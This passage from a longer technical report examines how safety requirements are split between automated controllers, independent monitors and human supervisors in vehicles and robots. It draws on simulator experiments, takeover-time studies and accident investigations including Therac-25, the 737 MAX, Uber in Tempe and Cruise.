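Terrosi and colleagues give their monitor a laser scanner that the main controller does not use, and describe separate sensors as good practice. This follows from the arithmetic above, because if the planner and the monitor rely on the same camera, any failure that hides a person from it defeats both. A fault in the software that processes sensor readings can have the same effect. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident off Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in the measured airflow angle.

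Giving a monitor its own sensors adds cost and weight, and often leaves it with less information than the main system. In February 2005, the crew of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London found the tanks that fed two of the engines empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel levels and could raise a warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was wrongly counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had access to more sensors. The rule made the monitor's warnings depend on the computers it was supposed to check.

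The safety of two sensors also depends on how they are combined. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 person in 100, independently. If either can trigger the brakes, the shuttle misses only 1 person in 10,000, but it stops for the false alarms of both sensors. If both have to agree, most false stops disappear, but the shuttle misses about 1 person in 50, twice the rate of either sensor alone.

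Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared sensors in their formula and think that good design can make the sensors' contribution small. This is plausible for measuring the shuttle's own speed, because the shuttle can detect a faulty reading by comparing several wheels, provided the comparison still works in a skid. It is much less plausible for detecting people, since a camera that has missed someone usually gives no sign of it. The best use of a second sensor is therefore to look for obstacles, while the monitor and the planner share the cross-checked speed measurement. The second sensor should also work on a different physical principle, because the same low sun dazzles two identical cameras. A laser scanner avoids this problem, but dense fog degrades both the scanner and the camera, so engineers still have to test the two together in fog or keep the shuttle out of it.

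## Controlled experiments on monitors and human operators

How much a monitor or human supervisor reduces a shuttle's risk depends on how many of the planner's dangerous mistakes they catch in time. Researchers measure this by letting automation fail in simulators, on test tracks and in robot laboratories, and counting how often the monitor or person prevents harm.

### A monitor for a controller that keeps learning

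Terrosi and colleagues, who found in simulation that training a controller can weaken its monitor, also showed how large the effect can be. Their controller was a single neural network that drove a simulated car through a town. They saved five versions of it, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The monitor, which did not learn, tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked when the car got too close to stop comfortably before reaching them.

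Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips with the monitor running, and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The table gives the results in default traffic.

| Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
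|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76 percent | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76 percent | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69 percent | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72 percent | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57 percent | 0.125 |

Between C2 and C5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42 percent, but the monitor caught a smaller share of the remaining crashes, and the monitored car crashed slightly more often. With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26 percent less often than C2 without the monitor but 18 percent more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with C5 and 0.154 times with C2. An engineer who had measured the monitor on C2 and assumed the figure still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent too low.

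The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes for every version at every traffic level, and the monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1. The reversal comes from one short course of training, and even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the reversal as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is in real cars.

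False alarms had no consequences in the experiment, which made the monitor look better than it is. Depending on the version and the traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in 0.4 to 1 percent of the checks made while the car was in no danger. At ten checks a second, 0.6 percent is one false alarm every 17 seconds on average. The researchers counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false, so some of these alarms were early warnings of a real crash. Even so, a real car could not brake anywhere near that often.

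### Forecasting a violation

A monitor that reacts only when a crash is close leaves little time to respond. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained monitors to predict violations up to three seconds ahead. They used two simulated cases. In one, an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, and a neural network estimates its distance from the line using camera images. In the other, a car must keep to its lane.

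The monitor receives the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent true distance from the line, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, which suits a manufacturer that buys the network from a supplier. The true distance comes from satellite positioning in this design, so part of the safety requirement moves to the positioning receiver.

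The monitor predicts a range of possible distances for each moment in the next three seconds. Engineers can act on the middle value or, more cautiously, on a value that the monitor predicts the aircraft will exceed only once in 200 times. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models and trained each one 30 times. The table shows the average results for the best model.

| Requirement | Value used | Violations forecast | Warnings that were correct |
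|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's distance from the centreline | Middle | 98.5 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Aircraft's distance from the centreline | Pessimistic | Almost 100 percent | 92.4 percent |
| Aircraft's heading | Middle | 61.8 percent | 80.4 percent |
| Aircraft's heading | Pessimistic | 93.2 percent | 30.8 percent |
| Car's position in its lane | Middle | 62.7 percent | 88.0 percent |
| Car's position in its lane | Pessimistic | 98.5 percent | 60.5 percent |

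The pessimistic setting produced similar numbers of false warnings for distance and heading, about 4,000 and 4,800. It looks far better for distance mainly because the test data contained roughly 20 times as many violations of the distance requirement, so a much larger share of the distance warnings were correct.

As a system improves, a larger share of its monitor's warnings can be false. The reported figures imply about 49,000 distance violations in the test data. If a better network cut these to 49 and the number of false warnings stayed the same, only about one warning in 80 would be correct. People responding to the warnings would soon learn to ignore them, even though the monitor would be as accurate as before.

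### Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", directly into robot movements. Some monitors for these robots adjust movements to prevent collisions, while others try to detect when the task is going wrong.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a collision filter called AEGIS. A second model, which reads images and text, names the object most likely to get in the robot's way. Other software locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. If h is the gap between the two, the filter chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies:

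dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that shrinks to zero as the gap does. For example, if α(h) is 2h per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but only 2 centimetres per second when 1 centimetre away. The gap can therefore keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated trials they made by adding obstacles to 16 household tasks. They report that it improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50 percent and task success by nearly 10 percent. They also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The ellipsoid could leave out part of the object, such as a jug's handle, because the software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20 percent of measured points farthest from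 the object's centre. The proof also doesn't cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds similar constraints into the process that generates the movement, so that the robot plans around the obstacle instead of correcting one action at a time. On SafeLIBERO, this avoided collisions in 82.81 percent of trials and completed the task in 81.62 percent, beating both an unguided robot and a filter on single actions. For scenes with moving obstacles, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that a filter with continuous tracking reduced the collision rate by over 43 percent on average, compared with a slower method that could analyse the scene only once.

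Speed is a general problem for monitors that have to understand a scene. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs that pair a fast geometric filter with a slower language-model check, which runs about once a second. The filter can keep a robot arm from hitting a cup but cannot detect whether the cup is full of hot tea. The slower check might recognise the tea, but an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre between checks.

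*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for signs that a task is failing. The detector compares the model's internal activity with the activity its training data produced. It also checks whether the model keeps changing its plans. The model plans a series of movements, carries out some of them and then plans again, so the detector can measure how far the new plan departs from the unused part of the old one.

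The detector was tested on six tasks with real robots and two models, with about 80 runs for each combination. On a score that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.94 for one model and 0.77 for the other. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to the 77 to 136 milliseconds the models took to generate their movements.

Such scores average over all possible alarm thresholds, but in use engineers have to pick one. For one model on a task with blocks, a threshold based on 20 successful runs caught 52 percent of failures and gave no false alarms. But about 70 percent of the test runs were failures, so fewer than 20 successful runs could have produced a false alarm. The true rate of false alarms could therefore still be as high as about 15 percent.

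The detector can also miss calm failures, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues therefore warn against relying on it alone around people. Detection is also of little use unless something can correct the failure. *FailSafe* (2025) describes an assistant model that both detects and corrects failures, and reports average performance gains of up to 22.6 percent on simulated tasks. However, a robot can complete more tasks without becoming safer for people nearby.

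### The ironies of automation

Engineers relied on people to catch automation errors long before they had monitors of this kind. Bainbridge (1983) examined this job in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly in process industries such as power and chemicals. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and operators no longer do the easier ones that kept them in practice.

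Bainbridge described several ways in which this weakens the operator:

- **Skill:** People lose fine control of a process when they stop practising it. They then have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.
- **Knowledge of the situation:** Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation.
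- **Attention:** Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- **Judgement:** If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen.

The obvious remedies have their own problems. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace human attention, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On the shuttle, software might correct for a slowly failing steering motor, and the supervisor would see nothing wrong until the software could no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

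Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most investment in training people. She ran no experiment, and the half-hour limit comes from earlier laboratory work. A road offers more to look at than a static display, so the limit may not apply exactly to drivers. Researchers can still test her prediction that people will respond badly to a failure after a long period without one.

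### How long a takeover takes

Studies of automated cars usually measure takeover time, the time from a request or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

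They also compared conditions within the same study, which shows more directly what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the automation reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Driver holds a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
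| Driver has already had one takeover in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request is audible instead of only visual (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time depends on how quickly they choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why they found no clear effect of age, although reactions slow as people get older.

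An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety requirement. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, point out that individual drivers may be much slower than average and that collisions come from the extremes. Suppose the shuttle supervisor's takeover times average 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One takeover in 20 then takes more than 5.6 seconds, and one in 100 takes more than 7.9. At 13.4 metres per second, the shuttle travels 36 metres during an average takeover and 106 metres during one of 7.9 seconds. The extra 2 seconds allowed earlier for a person to press the brake might be enough for an attentive supervisor but would be too short for many others.

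*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, including one on 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers had reported. Those takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure from the simulator studies, probably because manufacturers' test drivers expect failures and watch for them, while many people in the simulators had something else to do. Neither group is very similar to owners whose cars have driven without a fault for a year.

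Liang and colleagues focus on how much warning a car should give. Drivers with very little time respond quickly but badly, and often overreact. Drivers may mistake a warning that comes too early for a false alarm. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds of warning, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Another judged any warning under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

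Liang and colleagues propose measuring the takeover buffer, the time left once the driver has acted. With 7 seconds of warning, the average supervisor in the shuttle example has a buffer of 4.3 seconds, but the slowest 1 in 100 have not responded when the time runs out. Even a long buffer doesn't show that the driver responded correctly. Researchers commonly count a takeover as complete once the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal more than 10 percent, so swerving into the next lane also counts.

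### Eyes on the road

Drivers can take over too late even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

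Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise didn't prevent the crashes. The drivers saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a presentation from Volvo Cars, compares trust in the automation between the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who didn't. The sample is small, so the true crash rate in this situation could be about 19 to 39 percent, but even the lower figure is far too high for a part meant to catch the automation's errors.

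The result also shows a limit of driver monitoring. A gaze-tracking camera and a sensor that detects hands on the wheel would have found nothing wrong with these drivers, because such equipment measures posture and attention, and the drivers lacked the necessary expectation. The equipment can still catch a driver who is asleep or reading.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a milder version of the same effect in a simulator. Drivers faced three staged hazards, either while driving or while supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed. The supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most drivers anticipated the hazards instead of reacting to them.

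### Operators at a distance

A remote operator faces all these difficulties and also sees a delayed picture. Suppose video from the shuttle takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and a command takes 0.1 seconds to return. At 13.4 metres per second, the delay adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance, compared with 36 metres for an average takeover. A faster network wouldn't solve what is probably the larger problem, which Bainbridge saw in control rooms. An operator who receives a call from a shuttle she has not been watching starts without any feel for the situation.

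The European rules described earlier avoid the worst of this because they do not let a remote operator drive. Delay still matters when the operator confirms a manoeuvre while the shuttle is stopped. A cyclist riding at 6 metres per second moves 1.8 metres in 0.3 seconds, and much farther while the operator decides. As in the Tokyo case, the shuttle's own sensors therefore have to confirm that the way is clear. The remote operator can take on the requirement to interpret an unusual scene, but not the requirement to avoid a collision.

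### What simulators and test tracks leave out

People in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, and people on a test track know that they are in an experiment. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, 92 tested the same people under several conditions. Drivers respond about a second faster on their second takeover, so the published average takeover times are probably too short for a driver who has never had to take over before. A half-hour session also can't reproduce the effect of months without a failure.

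Testing how drivers respond to surprise also takes many drivers, because each one can be truly surprised only once. If all 76 drivers on the track had avoided the obstacle, the result would still have been consistent with a failure rate of almost 4 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 would crash, researchers would need about 3,000 drivers, all of whom avoid the obstacle, and each would need a long, uneventful drive first. Researchers can test a monitor on the same number of simulated emergencies overnight.

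When monitors are tested in simulation, the emergencies are only as realistic as the simulator. Terrosi and colleagues used a simplified laser scanner because a full simulation needed too much computing power. If the simulated fog, dirt or reflections differ from real ones, the monitor's measured coverage may be wrong, and running more simulated trips won't correct the error. Tests with real robots avoid this problem but are much smaller.

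### How monitors and people weaken as automation improves

Monitors and people can both become less effective as the main system improves, but for different reasons. Monitors can weaken because training the main system tends to leave the failures they handle worst. Engineers can detect this by testing the controller and monitor together after every change, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend, and can then improve the monitor. The robot studies don't show whether their detectors weaken in the same way, because the scores of 0.94 and 0.77 come from different models and such scores also depend on how often each model fails.

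People become less effective at taking over when failures are rare, because they get little practice and stop expecting to be needed. This applies to a driver whose car needs help only once a year. Bainbridge opposed adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. She preferred short periods of manual control in each shift, or practice in a simulator. Both are realistic for pilots and for staff in a remote centre, but a manufacturer can hardly require them of everyone who buys a car.

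The difference in speed matters most when a monitor's warning goes to a person. Sharifi and colleagues forecast three seconds ahead because they took that as the minimum human reaction time. Three seconds is enough for many drivers to touch the controls, but less than half of what a fully distracted driver needs. Forecasting further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because predictions of the aircraft's distance from the centreline became less accurate when the researchers extended them to 12 seconds. The monitor's warning should therefore start an automatic backup, such as braking. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion for failures that develop within seconds. She added that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

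People are more useful where the monitors are weakest and there is time to think. Someone watching a robot can see at once that it has picked up the wrong object or is about to tip over a full cup, even when its movements are smooth and its path is clear. For the shuttle, the equivalent job is to work out why it has stopped and whether its route still makes sense.

Engineers can also reverse the roles. In the F-16 rescue described earlier, the pilot was the main controller and the software was the backup. One rescue isn't enough to judge how reliable the software is, but this arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because boredom doesn't affect software and the pilot stays in practice by flying. A car can work the same way if the driver drives and the software brakes only when she fails to respond, but she then loses the convenience that people buy automated cars for.

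## Accident investigations: where an allocation failed

Accident investigators can often find out why a company depended on a monitor or supervisor that was unfit for the job, because they can read design documents and internal messages as well as recorded data. Experiments can measure how often a monitor or supervisor misses a staged emergency, but they can't explain that decision. To compare the cases below, it helps to ask what the machine was required to do or never do, which part or person had to ensure this, what the designers assumed about the other parts, and which of those assumptions was false.

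### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target and evened out the resulting beam with a filter. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The most important requirement was therefore that the machine never fire the high-current beam unless the target and filter were in its path.

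The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and hardware interlocks to ensure safe operation. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them, according to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). AECL's March 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

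In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it missed changes that an operator began and finished during that time. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much.

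The operator had little chance of noticing the overdose. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

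A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the software skipped the check.

The Tyler error also existed in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 kept tripping its fuses and breakers when new students used it, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced the trips to the same fault. Protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody had received an overdose. Accidents rarely allow such a close comparison between designs. The same error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 but fatal on the Therac-25 because of how the designers allocated the safety requirement.

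AECL's numbers also made later accidents harder to recognise. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switch design and claimed to have made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Later that year, a patient in Yakima developed burns after treatment. The hospital's physicist cited that figure when he wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose.

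After the Hamilton overdose, an independent consultant and Canadian regulators asked for a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. AECL agreed to add one only in 1987, together with a hardware interlock and a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse. These changes made hardware responsible again for part of the safety requirement. If AECL had only corrected the two programming errors, patients' safety would still have depended on the software having no others.

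### Boeing 737 MAX: four seconds for the pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a vane on the fuselage measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents began when one of the aircraft's vanes gave a reading that was far too high.

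The relevant safety requirement was that a false MCAS command must not lead to a loss of control. Boeing assigned most of it to the pilots, who were supposed to recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement, pull back on the control column, reverse the movement with switches on the column and, if it continued, cut power to the stabiliser motor. Because Boeing assumed that they would respond within four seconds, it rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic". Only the catastrophic grade rules out a design in which one failure can cause the accident, so MCAS could rely on a single angle-of-attack vane even though the aircraft had two.

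Boeing's assumption about pilot skill was the aviation equivalent of the controllability rating in ISO 26262. It lowered the standard for a sensor whose failure also made the pilots' job harder.

Boeing increased MCAS's authority during the design. It first intended the system for extreme manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speed in 2016 after flight tests.

| | First version | Final version at low speed |
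|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Steep angle and high acceleration in the manoeuvre | Steep angle only |
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Duration at 0.27 degrees per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |

Changing the trigger mattered as much as increasing the movement. In the first version, a faulty vane could activate MCAS only if a separate measurement of acceleration was also high. The later version dropped that condition, so one faulty vane was enough. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so the total movement could be larger. If the pilots reversed the movement and the vane still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. The officials at the US aviation regulator who decided on pilot training did not know that MCAS had been extended to low speed, and the flight manuals omitted MCAS.

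Boeing had tested the pilots' share of the safety requirement in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the failed vane, so its test pilots did not face the other warnings that a failed vane sets off. According to a US House committee's 2020 report, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in less than ten.

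On both flights, the captain's column began to shake soon after take-off to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS started only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with these warnings. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. After that crash, Boeing reminded pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

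Besides misjudging how quickly pilots would react, Boeing treated repeated MCAS commands, hidden among other alarms, as if they were the simple continuous stabiliser movement that pilots had practised for. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, acts only once per high angle-of-attack event, and never moves the stabiliser farther than pilots can counter with the column alone.

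### Uber in Tempe: software that left emergencies to a person

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

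The car had to avoid people in the road. Uber gave the software this task in ordinary traffic and relied on the operator in emergencies. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path, or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
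| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software withholds braking |
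| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along a lane. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing in such places, so the company had recognised the hazard but allocated responsibility for it almost entirely to the operator.

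Uber had also built in a one-second delay for emergencies, which it defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very rapid build-up of braking. The software held off braking for that second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. This prevented violent stops for false alarms. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software only slowed the car gradually, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

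Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only modestly. Judging by the recorded speeds, the woman was about 22 metres ahead when the delay began. The software limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking took more than a second to reach. If braking had started at once within the software's limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. Predicting her path earlier would have made a much larger difference.

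The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered, and because the Volvo's brake module couldn't rank commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above the pedestrian function's 43 mph limit. But an independent track test also found that the system avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

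That left only the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a simpler logging tablet, which let it run more cars. The operator in the crash was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

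Uber could have checked its assumption that the operator would be watching, because a camera in each car recorded the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The company therefore knew the assumption sometimes failed, but not how often.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. It concluded that such an operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the average takeover time in the simulator studies is also between 2 and 4 seconds, so a slow response could still have come too late.

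The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

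This order lists the operator first, although she was the last safeguard, and it is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own statement that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which uses Tempe as one of its examples, describes how an operator can become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for the outputs of a system that she did not create and may not understand well. The Tempe operator broke an explicit rule, so some of the blame was for her own conduct, but little besides that rule remained to protect against an emergency. The NTSB does not assign fault, but prosecutors later charged the operator and not the company.

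### Cruise in San Francisco: a safe stop that was not safe

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

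The car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise had designed its cars to move out of the way in some cases, because a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another one. The decision to move depended on the collision-detection software, which wrongly classified the impact as one to the side of the car, according to an engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned. A side camera recorded the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person. The planner therefore carried out a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable if the software's interpretation had been correct.

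The allocation relied on the false assumption that a car could still locate a person it had just hit. Object detectors are meant to detect people around a vehicle, and a person underneath it is largely out of view. Right after the collision, when someone was most likely to be under the car, the lack of a detection was therefore weak evidence that the way was clear.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay put after collisions of this kind. That is the right default after contact with a person, but a car that stays put after every light knock from a shopping trolley will sometimes block an ambulance. A better requirement would let the car move after a collision only when its sensors, or a person who can see all round it, have confirmed that nobody is under or against it. This check is needed even at low speed, because a car moving at walking pace can kill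 someone trapped beneath it.

### Texas in 2026, and final authority over the pedals

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system, and had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

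The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* (2026) adds that he said he had passed out, but that his phone contained searches about the software not being aggressive enough. Tesla's head of AI wrote that the driver kept the accelerator pressed even after the crash. The dead woman's family is suing Tesla, claiming in part that the automation failed to detect the end of the road and stop, according to Transport Topics (2026).

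The driver and Tesla may both have described the system's state correctly, because a system can be engaged and overridden at the same time. The data show that the pedal was pressed, but not why, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the preliminary report.

Tesla's design let the driver override the software's control of speed. Software sometimes brakes for a shadow or a plastic bag, and a driver who is about to be hit from behind has to be able to cancel the braking. The driver of a level 2 car is also responsible for driving it, so it would be odd to withhold the controls. But a pressed accelerator is an imperfect sign of what the driver wants. Someone who has fainted or mistaken the accelerator for the brake produces the same signal as someone escaping danger.

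The F-16 described earlier followed the opposite rule, since its software took over from an unconscious pilot. That was easier to justify, because almost no pilot wants to fly into the ground and the software intervened only after an alert pilot would have acted. A car has no such clear boundary, because it spends most of its time within a few metres of things it could hit and its software identifies them with less certainty.

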